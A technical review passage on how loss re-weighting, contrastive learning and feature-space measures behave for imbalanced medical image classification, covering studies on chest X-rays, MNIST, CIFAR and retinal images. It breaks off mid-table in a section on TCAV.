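The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. The fading began well after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy. People usually fine-tune BERT, a language model, for three or four epochs, but the predictions of its most unequally weighted versions took more than 100 to settle. Someone who stops training at the usual point may therefore see a clear effect of the weights.

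### Why the weights stop mattering under cross-entropy

The explanation involves the margin $m$ of a training image, which for a yes/no label is the score $z$ if the label is positive and $-z$ if it is negative. The cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is close to $e^{-m}$ once the image is well classified. Multiplying this by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

so a weight has the same effect as subtracting a constant from the margin. For a weight of 82, the ratio of negatives to positives for pneumonia in the NIH images, the constant is 4.4. The loss never quite reaches zero, so without regularization the margins keep growing, and a shift of 4.4 eventually becomes negligible.

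Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, identified this exponential tail as the cause. They proposed a loss whose tail shrinks like $1/m$ instead. To see the difference, suppose two training images have to share a fixed total margin, and one has a weight of 82. Minimizing each loss splits the total as follows, with the weighted image first:

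| Total margin | Exponential tail | Tail of $1/m$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.2 and 2.8 | 9.0 and 1.0 |
| 100 | 52 and 48 | 90 and 10 |
| 1,000 | 502 and 498 | 901 and 99 |

With the exponential tail, the two shares become almost equal as the total grows, whereas with the $1/m$ tail the weighted image always gets about nine times as much as the other.

The team tested this on images of cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training data. The table gives mean accuracy over ten runs on a balanced test set, with standard errors between 0.3 and 0.8 points. "To the end" means that training continued past 100% training accuracy.

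| Training | Cross-entropy | Tail of $1/m$ |
|---|---|---|
| To the end, no weights | 60.5% | 56.4% |
| To the end, inverse-frequency weights | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| To the end, stronger weights | 57.4% | 63.0% |
| Stopped early, inverse-frequency weights | 62.5% | 63.4% |

Weights helped the new loss, but they helped cross-entropy only when training stopped early. The table has no early-stopped network without weights, so some of the gain from 57.8% to 62.5% may come from stopping early rather than the weights.

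Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out how quickly the weights lose their influence in a linear classifier. If a straight boundary can separate the training data, gradient descent moves towards the boundary with the largest possible margin, whatever the weights. After $t$ steps, the remaining distance is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\log n + D + M}{\gamma\,\log t}$$

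where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\gamma$ is the largest achievable margin and $M$ limits how extreme the weights can be. The term $D$ measures how much the weights differ from the ideal ones, which concentrate on the examples nearest the boundary. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they change the speed and not the destination. But the bound shrinks very slowly. Halving its value at 1,000 steps takes a million steps.

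If no boundary separates the data, however, the weights have a permanent effect on where the model's boundary ends up.

### Four digits, two of them rare

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied the early phase of training in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They used four digits from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten numerals, with 100 training images for two of them and 10 for the other two. They trained a small convolutional network with ordinary cross-entropy, and again with each class weighted by its inverse frequency.

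With ordinary training, the network distinguished the two common digits from each other by step 40 and common from rare digits by step 150. It distinguished the two rare digits from each other only at step 183, after about 50 passes through the 220 images. With re-weighting, it had learned all of these distinctions about evenly by step 70. The pattern was similar on test images. The timing depended on the digits, since 0 and 1 are easier to distinguish than 2 and 3, but re-weighting sped up learning of the rare digits in every combination the team tried.

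To explain the order, they analysed a much simpler model that replaces all layers before the final one with a freely adjustable feature vector for each training image. If $H$ contains these vectors and $W$ the final-layer weights, the scores are $WH$. Training adjusts $W$ and $H$ so that $WH$ matches a label matrix $Z$, using a squared loss instead of cross-entropy. $Z$ has a row for each class and a column for each image. Each column has a 1 for the correct class and is then shifted to have a mean of zero.

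A singular value decomposition writes $Z$ as a sum of separate patterns, each with a strength called its singular value, $\sigma_i$. With two common and two rare classes, there are three patterns, which correspond to the distinctions in the digit experiment. If $R$ is the ratio of common to rare images and each rare class has one image, the singular values are $\sqrt{R}$ for the pattern that separates the two common classes, $\sqrt{(R+1)/2}$ for the one that separates common from rare, and 1 for the one that separates the two rare classes.

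Both $W$ and $H$ start out very small. The gradient for each is proportional to the current size of the other, so every pattern grows exponentially at first, and stronger patterns grow faster. If the starting values have size $\varepsilon$, the share of pattern $i$ that the model has learned by time $t$ is

$$\beta_i = \frac{G_i}{G_i + \sigma_i/\varepsilon^2 - 1}, \qquad G_i = \exp(2\lambda_i\sigma_i t)$$

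The growth factor $G_i$ starts at 1 and increases exponentially. In its exponent, $\lambda_i$ is the effective weight that the re-weighted loss gives to the pattern, and it equals 1 without re-weighting. For very small starting values, this curve becomes a sudden jump at a time proportional to

$$T_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i\lambda_i}$$

For their main result, Zhao and Thrampoulidis weighted each class by the inverse square root of its frequency. With $R = 10$, as in the digit experiment, the formulas give:

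| Distinction | $\sigma_i$ | $T_i$, no weights | $\lambda_i$ | $T_i$, re-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common against common | 3.16 | 0.32 | 1.05 | 0.30 |
| Common against rare | 2.35 | 0.43 | 1.25 | 0.34 |
| Rare against rare | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.32 | 0.30 |

Without re-weighting, the model takes 3.2 times as long to learn the last distinction as the first. Re-weighting reduces this ratio to 1.13, and the ratio stays below 1.42 however large the imbalance.

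The model predicts the correct order but not the correct spacing. The real network took almost four times as long to separate common from rare digits as to separate the common digits from each other, compared with 1.35 times in the model. The network also used inverse frequencies as weights, while the model used their square roots. With inverse frequencies, the model has effective weights of 0.1, 0.18 and 1 and learns in exactly the reverse order, with the rare digits first and the common ones last. The real network showed no general reversal, so the model is better evidence for why re-weighting speeds up learning of rare classes than for how much it does so.

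### The same features in the end

The re-weighted and ordinary versions of this model reach the same solution. The model is flexible enough to match every label exactly, so it can reduce the loss to zero whatever the weights are. In the formula, $\beta_i$ approaches 1 for any positive $\lambda_i$. If both versions start from the same small values, aligned with the patterns in $Z$, they also end with the same $W$ and $H$, so re-weighting has no lasting effect on the features or the final layer.

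That conclusion depends on the feature vectors being free. A real network has to compute its features from pixels with filters that all images share, and many different filters could fit the same training labels. The model can't show which of these filters a network would learn, or how well the features would work on new images.

The set-up also differs from chest X-rays, where each finding has its own yes/no output. A model with only two classes has a single distinction to learn, so weights can't change the order of learning. A network learning fourteen findings at once could still learn the common ones first. But the weighted BCE in the 2022 chest X-ray study doesn't favour rare findings over common ones, so it may do less to correct that order than re-weighting did for the digits.

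### Retraining only the final layer

Researchers can test the role of the final layer more directly by freezing the features and training a new final layer. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2020), Kang and colleagues trained networks on photographs without balancing the classes, then retrained the final layer with balancing. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes their finding that features learned from ordinary, unbalanced sampling can support good recognition of rare classes. If so, much of the damage from imbalance would lie in the final layer.

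Terven and colleagues applied the same idea to networks already trained with Balanced Softmax, a loss that corrects for how common each class is. They froze the features and retrained the final layer on batches with equal numbers of images per class. Accuracy on the rarest classes rose by 6.9 points on ImageNet-LT and 9.8 points on Places-LT, two photograph datasets with a few common classes and many rare ones, but overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT fell.

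The features were frozen, so they cannot have caused these gains. This means the final layer can make poor use of the features even after training with an imbalance loss. But the experiment can't show how good the features would have been without Balanced Softmax, because every network used it.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) did compare features in *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution*. They fine-tuned CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and their captions, on the same two datasets, using either ordinary cross-entropy or a loss that adjusts each class's score for its frequency. They then ignored the final layer and classified each test image by the labels of the images with the most similar features.

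| Dataset and classes | Cross-entropy | Frequency-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT, common | 74.6% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet-LT, rare | 66.1% | 66.4% |
| Places-LT, common | 44.5% | 44.1% |
| Places-LT, rare | 47.9% | 48.8% |

The differences are below one point, and Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement on rare classes comes from the final layer. This is the most direct measurement of features among these studies, but it probably underestimates how much a loss can change them. The team kept CLIP's parameters fixed and trained only a small number of additional ones, so the features had little room to change. Chest X-ray researchers usually fine-tune the whole network, starting from one pretrained on ordinary photographs that contain no pathology.

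### An argument from neural collapse

The strongest theoretical argument on the other side starts from neural collapse, a pattern observed late in training on balanced data. The feature vectors of the images in each class move towards a single point. The points for different classes spread out, with the same angle between any two, and the final-layer weights line up with them.

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* that every class must have the same average loss in such a symmetric arrangement. Training therefore cannot converge to that arrangement if the class losses stay unequal. Imbalance usually leaves rare classes with a higher loss, so a suitable weighting could change where the features end up.

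The theorem measures inequality relative to the mean loss, so average losses of 0.002 and 0.006 are as unequal as losses of 2 and 6. It also assumes that the network's parameters converge. Xu and colleagues show that the parameters grow without bound when a network is trained with cross-entropy on separable data without regularization, so the theorem doesn't apply there. L2 regularization prevents this growth, which is another reason to expect it to preserve the effect of re-weighting.

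The team also tested weighting schemes on CIFAR-100-LT, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a ResNet-32 that they trained for 200 epochs. The columns give the ratio between the largest and smallest class, and the figures are mean accuracies over three runs:

| Loss | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 45.5% | 41.6% | 36.8% |
| Inverse frequency | 47.7% | 38.2% | 25.3% |
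| Class-balanced | 48.1% | 43.3% | 39.1% |
| Focal | 48.7% | 42.1% | 38.2% |
| The team's method | 52.6% | 47.9% | 43.1% |

At a ratio of 200, inverse-frequency weights lowered accuracy by more than 11 points, so the weights still had an effect after 200 epochs. This needn't contradict Byrd and Lipton, since standard residual networks use batch normalization, and the effect of weighting also persisted with batch normalization in their experiment.

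It is less clear whether re-weighting changed the features. The team tracked three measures of neural collapse. Only one depends on the features alone. It measures their spread within each class, and it reached fairly low values under most of the losses. Their method stood out on the other two, which measure how the final-layer weights are arranged and how well the class averages line up with them. A better final layer could therefore explain much of the advantage.

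Their weighting formula also fits the theorem poorly. It sets the class weights to make the weighted losses equal, so a class with a high loss gets less weight. The theorem requires the unweighted losses to be equal, which would normally mean giving such a class more weight. A separate factor that favours classes appearing in few training batches partly offsets this. The measured losses did become more equal, but the formula doesn't explain why.

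### A comparison of losses on chest X-rays

The CXR-LT 2026 challenge asked teams to classify 30 findings, many of them rare, on chest X-rays from the Spanish PadChest dataset. *Loss Design and Architecture Selection for Long-Tailed Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification* (Sulake, 2026) describes the fifth-place entry and compares several losses on about 143,000 images, a tenth of them held out for validation.

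The best-performing loss, LDAM-DRW, demands a larger margin for rarer findings and adds class weights only after 60% of the training epochs. The delay lets the network learn general features before the weights take effect. These are the results for a ResNet-50:

| Training | AUROC | AP | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCE | 0.841 | 0.325 | 0.322 |
| LDAM-DRW | 0.844 | 0.424 | 0.268 |
| LDAM-DRW, then a retrained final layer | 0.883 | 0.430 | 0.323 |

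LDAM-DRW raised AP by 0.10 but barely changed AUROC, which is possible because AP gives so much weight to the top of the ranking. The two networks did not have equal scores, unlike those in the 2022 comparison of four losses on the NIH images. Because LDAM-DRW changes margins as well as weights, the result doesn't show which change helped.

Retraining only the final layer then raised AUROC by 0.039, far more than changing the loss had. The final layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 weights for each finding, and changing those weights can reorder the images even if the features stay the same. So a difference in AUROC or AP between two losses doesn't prove that they produced different features. With a ConvNeXt-Base network, though, retraining the final layer raised AP from 0.486 to 0.504 but slightly lowered AUROC.

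Sulake recommends LDAM-DRW as the default, citing its advantage across all the architectures tested. But the results include a BCE network only for ResNet-50, so there is no comparison for LDAM-DRW on the other architectures. There are also no repeated runs, and the entry's best validation AP was 0.52, compared with 0.395 on the official test set. The study reports scores and a few class activation maps, but it does not use concept detectors, linear probes or any other method to compare the features that the losses produced.

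### What to expect from a chest X-ray network

All four losses in the NIH comparison have exponential tails, including the focal loss. For a well-classified image, both $1-p$ and $-\log p$ are close to $e^{-m}$, so the focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ shrinks like $e^{-3m}$. According to the theory, the choice among these losses would have little lasting effect if a network trained without regularization until it separated its training images, and then for much longer. Khakzar and colleagues trained for 50 epochs, which may be far too short, and both ResNet50 and DenseNet use batch normalization. It is therefore plausible that the features still differed at the end of training, but we can't tell from these results whether the difference would favour pathology.

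Loss weights should matter even more when training is shorter. This is consistent with the 2017 study of the NIH images, in which weighted cross-entropy raised AUROC for some findings.

If a network has fully separated the training images with a finding from those without it, its AUROC on those images is 1, which is easy to check. This may happen sooner for some findings than for others. A large network could memorize a couple of hundred hernias long before it fits nearly 20,000 infiltration labels, many of which are probably wrong. The effect of re-weighting might then fade first for hernia, where re-weighting was most needed, and persist for infiltration, where the imbalance is mild.

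If the weights mainly speed up learning, the gap in the number of concept detectors between BCE and weighted BCE should shrink as training continues. Counting detectors every few epochs would show whether it does. If the comparison is repeated with stronger L2 regularization, the gap should also last longer.

A less compute-intensive test would be to freeze the features of a BCE network and retrain only its final layer with a weighted loss. The concept counts couldn't change, because the units would be the same. The predicted probabilities would rise, and the class activation maps could change too, because they depend on the final-layer weights. If these changes matched the ones Khakzar and colleagues reported, the maps and higher probabilities would no longer be evidence of better features, and only the concept counts would still support their claim.

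## Contrastive training on imbalanced medical images: measuring the feature space without concept labels

With cross-entropy, a network learns its features and its final layer together, which makes it hard to tell which one an imbalance loss affects. Supervised contrastive learning trains them in two stages. The first shapes the features with a loss that compares images with one another, and the second freezes the features and fits a linear final layer. If the second stage uses balanced data, any damage from imbalance must be in the features. Researchers can look for this damage without concept labels by treating each image's features as a point in a space and checking which images lie close together.

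### A loss that compares images

The method comes from Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*. They make two randomly altered copies, or views, of every image in a batch, for example by cropping it differently. The network turns view $i$ into a vector $z_i$ of length 1, so the dot product of two vectors is 1 if they are identical and −1 if they are opposite. Writing $s_{ij} = e^{z_i\cdot z_j/\tau}$ for the similarity of two views, the loss for view $i$ is

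$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)} \log\frac{s_{ip}}{\sum_{a\in A(i)} s_{ia}}$$

Here $A(i)$ contains all other views in the batch, and $P(i)$ contains those with the same label as $i$. Researchers call the views in $P(i)$ positives, but we call them partners to avoid confusion with images that show a finding. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The network lowers the loss by moving each view towards its partners and away from views of the other class. An older version of the loss doesn't use labels, so each view has only one partner, the other view of the same image.

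Khosla and colleagues developed the loss on datasets such as ImageNet, whose thousand classes are about equally common. Medical datasets often have two classes, one of them rare.

### When nearly every image has the same label

Suppose a batch has 256 images, or 512 views, and the network sends all of them to the same point. Every fraction in the formula is then 1/511, and the loss for each view is $\ln 511$, or 6.24. Now suppose the network sends the two classes to opposite points. At a temperature of 0.07, views of the other class add practically nothing to the denominator, so the loss falls to $\ln|P(i)|$. The size of this drop depends on how many rare images the batch contains:

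| Rare images in the batch | Drop for a common view | Drop for a rare view | Mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 13 | 0.05 | 3.02 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 4.63 | 0.07 |

When a batch contains three rare images, perfectly separating the classes lowers the mean loss by only a tenth as much as in a balanced batch. Over four fifths of that reduction comes from the six views of the rare images. The loss on the other 506 views is almost the same whether the rare class is at the same point on the sphere as they are or on the opposite side.

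Mildenberger, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *A Tale of Two Classes*, derived a related result for the start of training. An untrained ResNet-50 sends almost any image to nearly the same point. In their tests, the mean cosine similarity was about 0.998 or higher, even between artificial patterns chosen to look different. Close to such a point, the gradient for view $i$ has an upper bound that is roughly proportional to

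$$1 - \frac{|P(i)|}{|A(i)|}$$

For a common view, this factor is 0.50 in the balanced batch but 0.012 in the batch with three rare images, so the common class gets very little push away from the starting point in the second batch.

The proof assumes an untrained network, but medical classifiers more often start from one pretrained on ImageNet. For a ResNet-50 pretrained this way, the same team measured a mean similarity of only 0.09 on natural photographs. The proof also leaves open why larger batches made the team's results worse. The team attributes this to the larger number of partners, but the bound depends on the share of partners, which hardly changes with batch size.

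### Seven datasets with two classes

Mildenberger and colleagues tested the loss on three sets of nature photographs and four sets of medical images. The photograph sets pair oaks with other flowering plants, bees with wasps, and hoofed mammals with carnivores. One class made up 50%, 5% or 1% of the training images, while the total number of images stayed the same. After contrastive training, they fitted the final layer on a small balanced subset and measured accuracy on a balanced test set, where guessing gives 50%.

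As the rarer class shrank from 50% to 1% of the images, accuracy with the contrastive loss fell from 94% to 54% on plants, from 93% to 56% on insects and from 81% to 57% on mammals. Accuracy with weighted cross-entropy fell less steeply, from 81% to 60% on plants. It overtakes the contrastive loss at around 20% rare images according to the main text, but between 10% and 7.5% according to the supplement.

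The team first examined the features with two established measures, the mean distance between the two views of an image and the mean distance between views of the same class. Small values are supposed to indicate a well-organized space. Both were close to zero at every level of imbalance, because a network that maps every image to one point also puts members of the same class close together.

Their own two measures compare these distances with the distances to other images:

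- Sample alignment accuracy (SAA) is the share of images whose two views are closer to each other than to any other view.
- Class alignment consistency (CAC) looks at the nearest 5% of views around each view and takes the share that have the same label, averaged over all views.

A toy example with six images, one view each, shows the difference. The points lie on a line instead of a sphere, and each neighbourhood consists of the two nearest points.

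| | Space A | Space B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy images at | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 0.001, 0.018 |
| Diseased images at | 10, 11, 13 | 0.003, 0.007, 0.012 |
| Mean distance within a class | 2 | 0.009 |
| CAC | 1 | 0.42 |

In space A, both neighbours of every image share its label, so CAC is 1. In space B, the shares of neighbours with the same label are 1/2, 1/2, 0, 1, 1/2 and 0 for the six images from left to right, with a mean of 0.42. Random labels would give 0.40, since two of the five other images share each image's label. B looks far better than A on mean distance within a class, even though B's classes are mixed.

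On the plant images with strong imbalance, SAA was 0 and CAC was close to 50%, the value that random mixing would give in a balanced set. Across all datasets and training methods, CAC predicted the linear layer's accuracy fairly well ($R^2$ = 0.69), while the established measures had almost no correlation with accuracy.

The correlation is partly expected, because CAC uses the same class labels as the accuracy and roughly measures how well an image's neighbours would predict its class. CAC also depends only on the order of the distances, so shrinking space A by a factor of a thousand would leave CAC at 1. It therefore detects mixing of the classes but not the collapse itself. On data with 5% positives, random mixing would give a CAC of about 0.90, so a value from an ordinary chest X-ray test set is hard to interpret without this baseline.

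### Two remedies

The first remedy, Supervised Minority, uses labels only for the rare class. It still pulls rare images together, but pairs each view of a common image only with the other view of the same image. The second, Supervised Prototypes, fixes two opposite points on the sphere, one per class. It pulls a view towards its class's point only while their cosine similarity is at most 0.5. Above 0.5, it uses only the loss without labels, so that images of one class don't all end up in the same place.

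With 1% rare images, Supervised Minority reached 85% accuracy on plants, 79% on insects and 75% on mammals, which is 18 to 31 points above the ordinary contrastive loss. With 5%, the gains were 20 to 34 points. On the medical images, the team reported AUROC:

| Training | Infarction, heart MRI (4%) | Fractures, X-ray (21%) | Pneumonia, chest X-ray (35%) | Breast ultrasound (37%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
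| Weighted cross-entropy | 0.724 | 0.798 | 0.988 | 0.751 |
| Supervised contrastive | 0.619 | 0.848 | 0.995 | 0.751 |
| Best of the earlier remedies | 0.757 | 0.882 | 0.996 | 0.905 |
| Supervised Minority | 0.777 | 0.823 | 0.996 | 0.864 |
| Supervised Prototypes | 0.779 | 0.860 | 0.998 | 0.907 |

The percentages are the shares of the smaller class. The heart data fit the explanation best, because they are the most imbalanced and the ordinary contrastive loss does worse there than weighted cross-entropy. The ultrasound result fits less well, because Supervised Prototypes raised AUROC by 0.156 even though the imbalance is mild, so the remedies probably help for other reasons too. For fractures, an earlier method that limits the number of partners per view did better than both remedies.

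Another experiment supports the idea that the common class causes the collapse. On the insect dataset with 5% rare images, the team gradually restored label supervision for the common class. Accuracy was 84% with none restored, still 80% at the 90% level, and 64% at the 99% level.

The collapse was obvious from accuracy and, in the heart data, from AUROC, so these networks are not an example of equal scores with different features. A neighbourhood measure could also compare two networks with equal scores, but CAC alone wouldn't identify what they had learned. For pneumothorax, a network that groups images by whether they show a chest drain could have a similar CAC to one that groups them by whether they show a collapsed lung.

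### Training on the metric itself

Scholz, Erdur and colleagues (2024), in *Imbalance-aware loss functions improve medical image classification*, took another route and built losses from two metrics that people often use for imbalanced data. One is the F1 score and the other is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between predicted and true labels. Both rely on counts of correct and incorrect predictions, which jump when an output crosses the cut-off, so gradient descent can't use them directly. The team replaced the counts with sums of the outputs $p_i$:

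$$TP = \sum_i y_i p_i, \quad FP = \sum_i (1-y_i)p_i, \quad FN = \sum_i y_i(1-p_i), \quad TN = \sum_i (1-y_i)(1-p_i)$$

(Their printed formula for $TN$ repeats the one for $FP$, presumably by mistake.) The losses are then $1-F1$ and $1-MCC$, with

$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}, \qquad MCC = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

They tested these losses alone and added to cross-entropy. One dataset contained brain MRI scans of 1,174 patients with three types of glioma, a brain tumour, in shares of about 80%, 12% and 8%. The other contained 1,542 retinal photographs showing no, early or advanced glaucoma. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies within each class:

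| Training | Glioma, balanced accuracy | Glioma, AUROC | Glaucoma, balanced accuracy | Glaucoma, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Cross-entropy + F1 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Cross-entropy + MCC | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| MCC alone | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Cross-entropy, oversampling | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Cross-entropy + F1, oversampling | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.90 |

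The team gets its headline gain of 12.7% on glioma by comparing the last row with the first. Most of it comes from oversampling, which puts equal numbers of each class into every batch. With plain cross-entropy, oversampling raised balanced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.61. AUROC hardly changed for any combination that included cross-entropy, as we would expect if training mostly shifted the outputs towards the rare classes. The gain in balanced accuracy therefore isn't evidence of better features.

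The new losses were unreliable when used alone. When trained with the F1 loss alone, the network never correctly identified early glaucoma. Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, proved that as the rare class's share of the data approaches zero, the fraction of its cases detected by the classifier with the best possible F1 score or MCC also approaches zero. Early glaucoma makes up 19% of the photographs, so this result may not explain the failure, but it is a reason for caution with rarer findings.

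### How much a two-dimensional plot can show

Scholz and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the 256 features before the final layer for the glioma scans. t-SNE arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that neighbours stay together. The rarest tumour type, oligodendroglioma, formed a clearer cluster after training with cross-entropy plus MCC than after training with either loss alone. But they plotted only the first of four training runs, picked the models with the best and worst F1 scores, and did not quantify the clustering.

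The method itself adds a further problem. t-SNE converts the distances $d_{ij}$ from point $i$ into neighbour probabilities, and then searches for positions on the plane with similar probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that for any clustered dataset there is another with arbitrarily weak clusters and exactly the same possible t-SNE plots. The proof relies on the fact that adding the same constant to all squared distances between points leaves t-SNE's input similarities unchanged, because it multiplies their numerator and denominator by the same factor.

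Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart. The silhouette score is the difference between these distances divided by the larger one, which is 2/3. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.44 and lowers the score to 0.04, but the plot could look identical. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with real data on 2,638 cells, and also proved that tiny changes to the distances can produce very different plots.

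The disguised dataset keeps the order of the distances, so a plot with clear clusters can still suggest which images are neighbours, but it can't support a claim that one loss packs a class more tightly than another. For that, Scholz and colleagues could have computed the silhouette score or CAC from the original 256 features in all four runs. Mildenberger and colleagues warn that the relative scaling in UMAP, a similar plotting method, can also hide a collapsed space by spreading it out.

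### Eighteen models and their nearest neighbours

Comparing two networks feature by feature doesn't work, because unit 7 in one has no particular relation to unit 7 in the other. Their lists of neighbours are comparable. For each image, find the $k$ nearest other images in network A and in network B, and take the share that appear in both lists. If A's three nearest images are numbers 4, 9 and 17 and B's are 9, 21 and 30, the share is 1/3. Averaging over $N$ images gives the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap:

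$$\text{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, applied this measure to 18 public models that researchers use as ready-made feature extractors. On 2,500 chest X-rays with $k = 10$, the mean overlap between two models was 0.091, or less than one shared neighbour in ten. Overlap with an untrained network was 0.036, and random neighbour lists would give 0.004.

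They then tested whether each model's mean overlap with the other 17 correlated with the AUROC of linear classifiers trained on its features for 14 findings. The Spearman rank correlation was −0.185, with a corrected p-value of 0.463. With only 18 models, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 0.3, so a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible. Also, testing whether models with more typical features are more accurate isn't quite the same as testing whether models with equal AUROC have similar features.

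A controlled experiment in the same study addresses that question more directly. The team trained vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, to predict 13 findings from 121,135 chest X-rays. All started from the same pretrained weights, and pairs that differed only in their random seed had an overlap of 0.06 to 0.07, or 0.10 with a second training recipe. Networks trained without finding labels, for example by matching images to reports or filling in hidden patches, had overlaps of 0.41 to 0.80 between seeds. Perhaps a few labels per image constrain only a small part of the feature space. In a comparison between BCE and an imbalance loss, the seed alone could therefore change nine neighbours out of ten, which would make an effect of the loss very hard to detect.

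Networks whose nearest neighbours overlap little can still encode the same findings. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues fitted a linear mapping from one public model's features to another's, using 4,096 unlabelled X-rays. Classifiers trained on one model kept 98.7% of their AUROC on average when applied to the mapped features of another. Neighbours can still differ because they depend on all the features, while a linear classifier may need only a few. Suppose X-rays A, B and C lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), where the first coordinate reflects disease and the second reflects the patient's position. C is the nearest neighbour of A. If the second coordinate is multiplied by four, B becomes the nearest, but a classifier that reads only the first coordinate gives the same outputs.

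Distances in these spaces also correspond poorly to clinical similarity. For each of 300 reference X-rays, a radiologist chose which of two others was clinically more similar. The models' distances matched the radiologist's choice in 43% to 51% of cases, no better than guessing, while two radiologists agreed with each other in 73 of 100 cases.

The models' agreement had more to do with where an X-ray came from than with its findings. The source dataset alone explained 48% of the variation in overlap between X-rays, the view (the direction of the X-ray beam) 36%, and the 14 findings 10%. After accounting for the dataset, the view, and the patient's age and sex, the findings explained less than 1%. On another dataset, a linear classifier could identify the scanner's manufacturer from the features with 86% accuracy. Two networks can therefore share neighbours because both group images by hospital,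 and the overlap alone doesn't reveal this. The team could tell only because they had labels for the datasets, views and findings. They would have needed labels for drains to check whether the networks grouped images by drains.

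## Retina and skin classifiers: whether a concept that can be read out is also used

With images labeled for a concept, such as a chest drain, researchers can test whether the concept can be read out of a network's features and whether the network's predictions depend on it. A linear probe is a reasonably good test of the first. The second is harder to test, and most of the relevant experiments used retinal photographs, skin images and brain scans instead of chest X-rays.

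### Linear probes

Suppose a researcher passes 400 chest X-rays through a trained network and records the 1,024 averaged activations $a$ for each. With labels for drains, the researcher can fit a linear probe:

$$P(\text{drain}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+u\cdot a)}}$$

Fitting the probe changes only the weights $u$ and the constant $b$, not the network. If the probe recognizes drains well on new images, the layer encodes drains. The images must be new because a linear model with 1,024 activations can almost always fit the labels of 400 training images perfectly, even if those labels are random.

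A probe's score doesn't depend on how the network spreads a concept over its units, whereas a count of concept detectors does. If a rotation $Q$ mixes the units' activations $a$, applying the same rotation to the probe's weights $u$ gives the same outputs, since $(Qu)\cdot(Qa) = u\cdot a$.

A good probe score doesn't show that the network uses the concept, and it may only reflect a correlation in the test images. Suppose a network encodes pneumothorax perfectly but encodes nothing about drains. Half the test images show a pneumothorax, and a drain appears in 80% of those and 5% of the rest. A probe that predicts a drain for every pneumothorax would then be right 87.5% of the time. Testing the probe only on images with a pneumothorax would remove the correlation, and its AUROC for drains would be 0.5.

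### From a probe to a concept activation vector

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method that measures how the network's output responds to a concept. It has become known as TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". For a concept in retinal photographs, it works as follows:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), and a set of random images for comparison.
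2. Pass both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The vector $v$ of length 1 that is perpendicular to its boundary and points towards the concept images is the concept activation vector (CAV).
4. For each image $x$ of the class under study, calculate how fast the class score $z_k$ rises when the activations move slightly in the direction of $v$:

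$$S_k(x) = \nabla z_k(a(x))\cdot v$$

5. The TCAV score is the share of these images for which $S_k(x)$ is positive.
6. Repeat the procedure with other random images, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5.

If five images have sensitivities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.05, the TCAV score is 0.8, because four of the five are positive. Dividing all five sensitivities by a thousand wouldn't change it. A TCAV score near 1 therefore means that the concept raises the classifier's output for the class in nearly all images, but the increase may be tiny.

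The t-test is needed because any two sets of images yield a CAV, even if no concept distinguishes them. It correctly rejected a high score for the concept "dotted" in one layer of a network that recognized zebras. But the test is fairly lenient. If each run scores either 0 or 1, a mean of 0.56 over 500 runs is significant. The concept images are also the same in every run, so even 30 images chosen at random could pass, because whatever they happen to share would push all 500 vectors in a similar direction. Repeating the procedure with many random sets in place of the concept images would show how often this happens.

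### Diabetic retinopathy, grade by grade

Kim and colleagues applied the method to a network that graded diabetic retinopathy from level 0 (none) to level 4 (proliferative, the most severe). They used a variant in which the comparison images show other concepts instead of random content, so the scores compare concepts with one another. A medical expert reviewed the results:

| Grade | Concept | TCAV score |
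|---|---|---|
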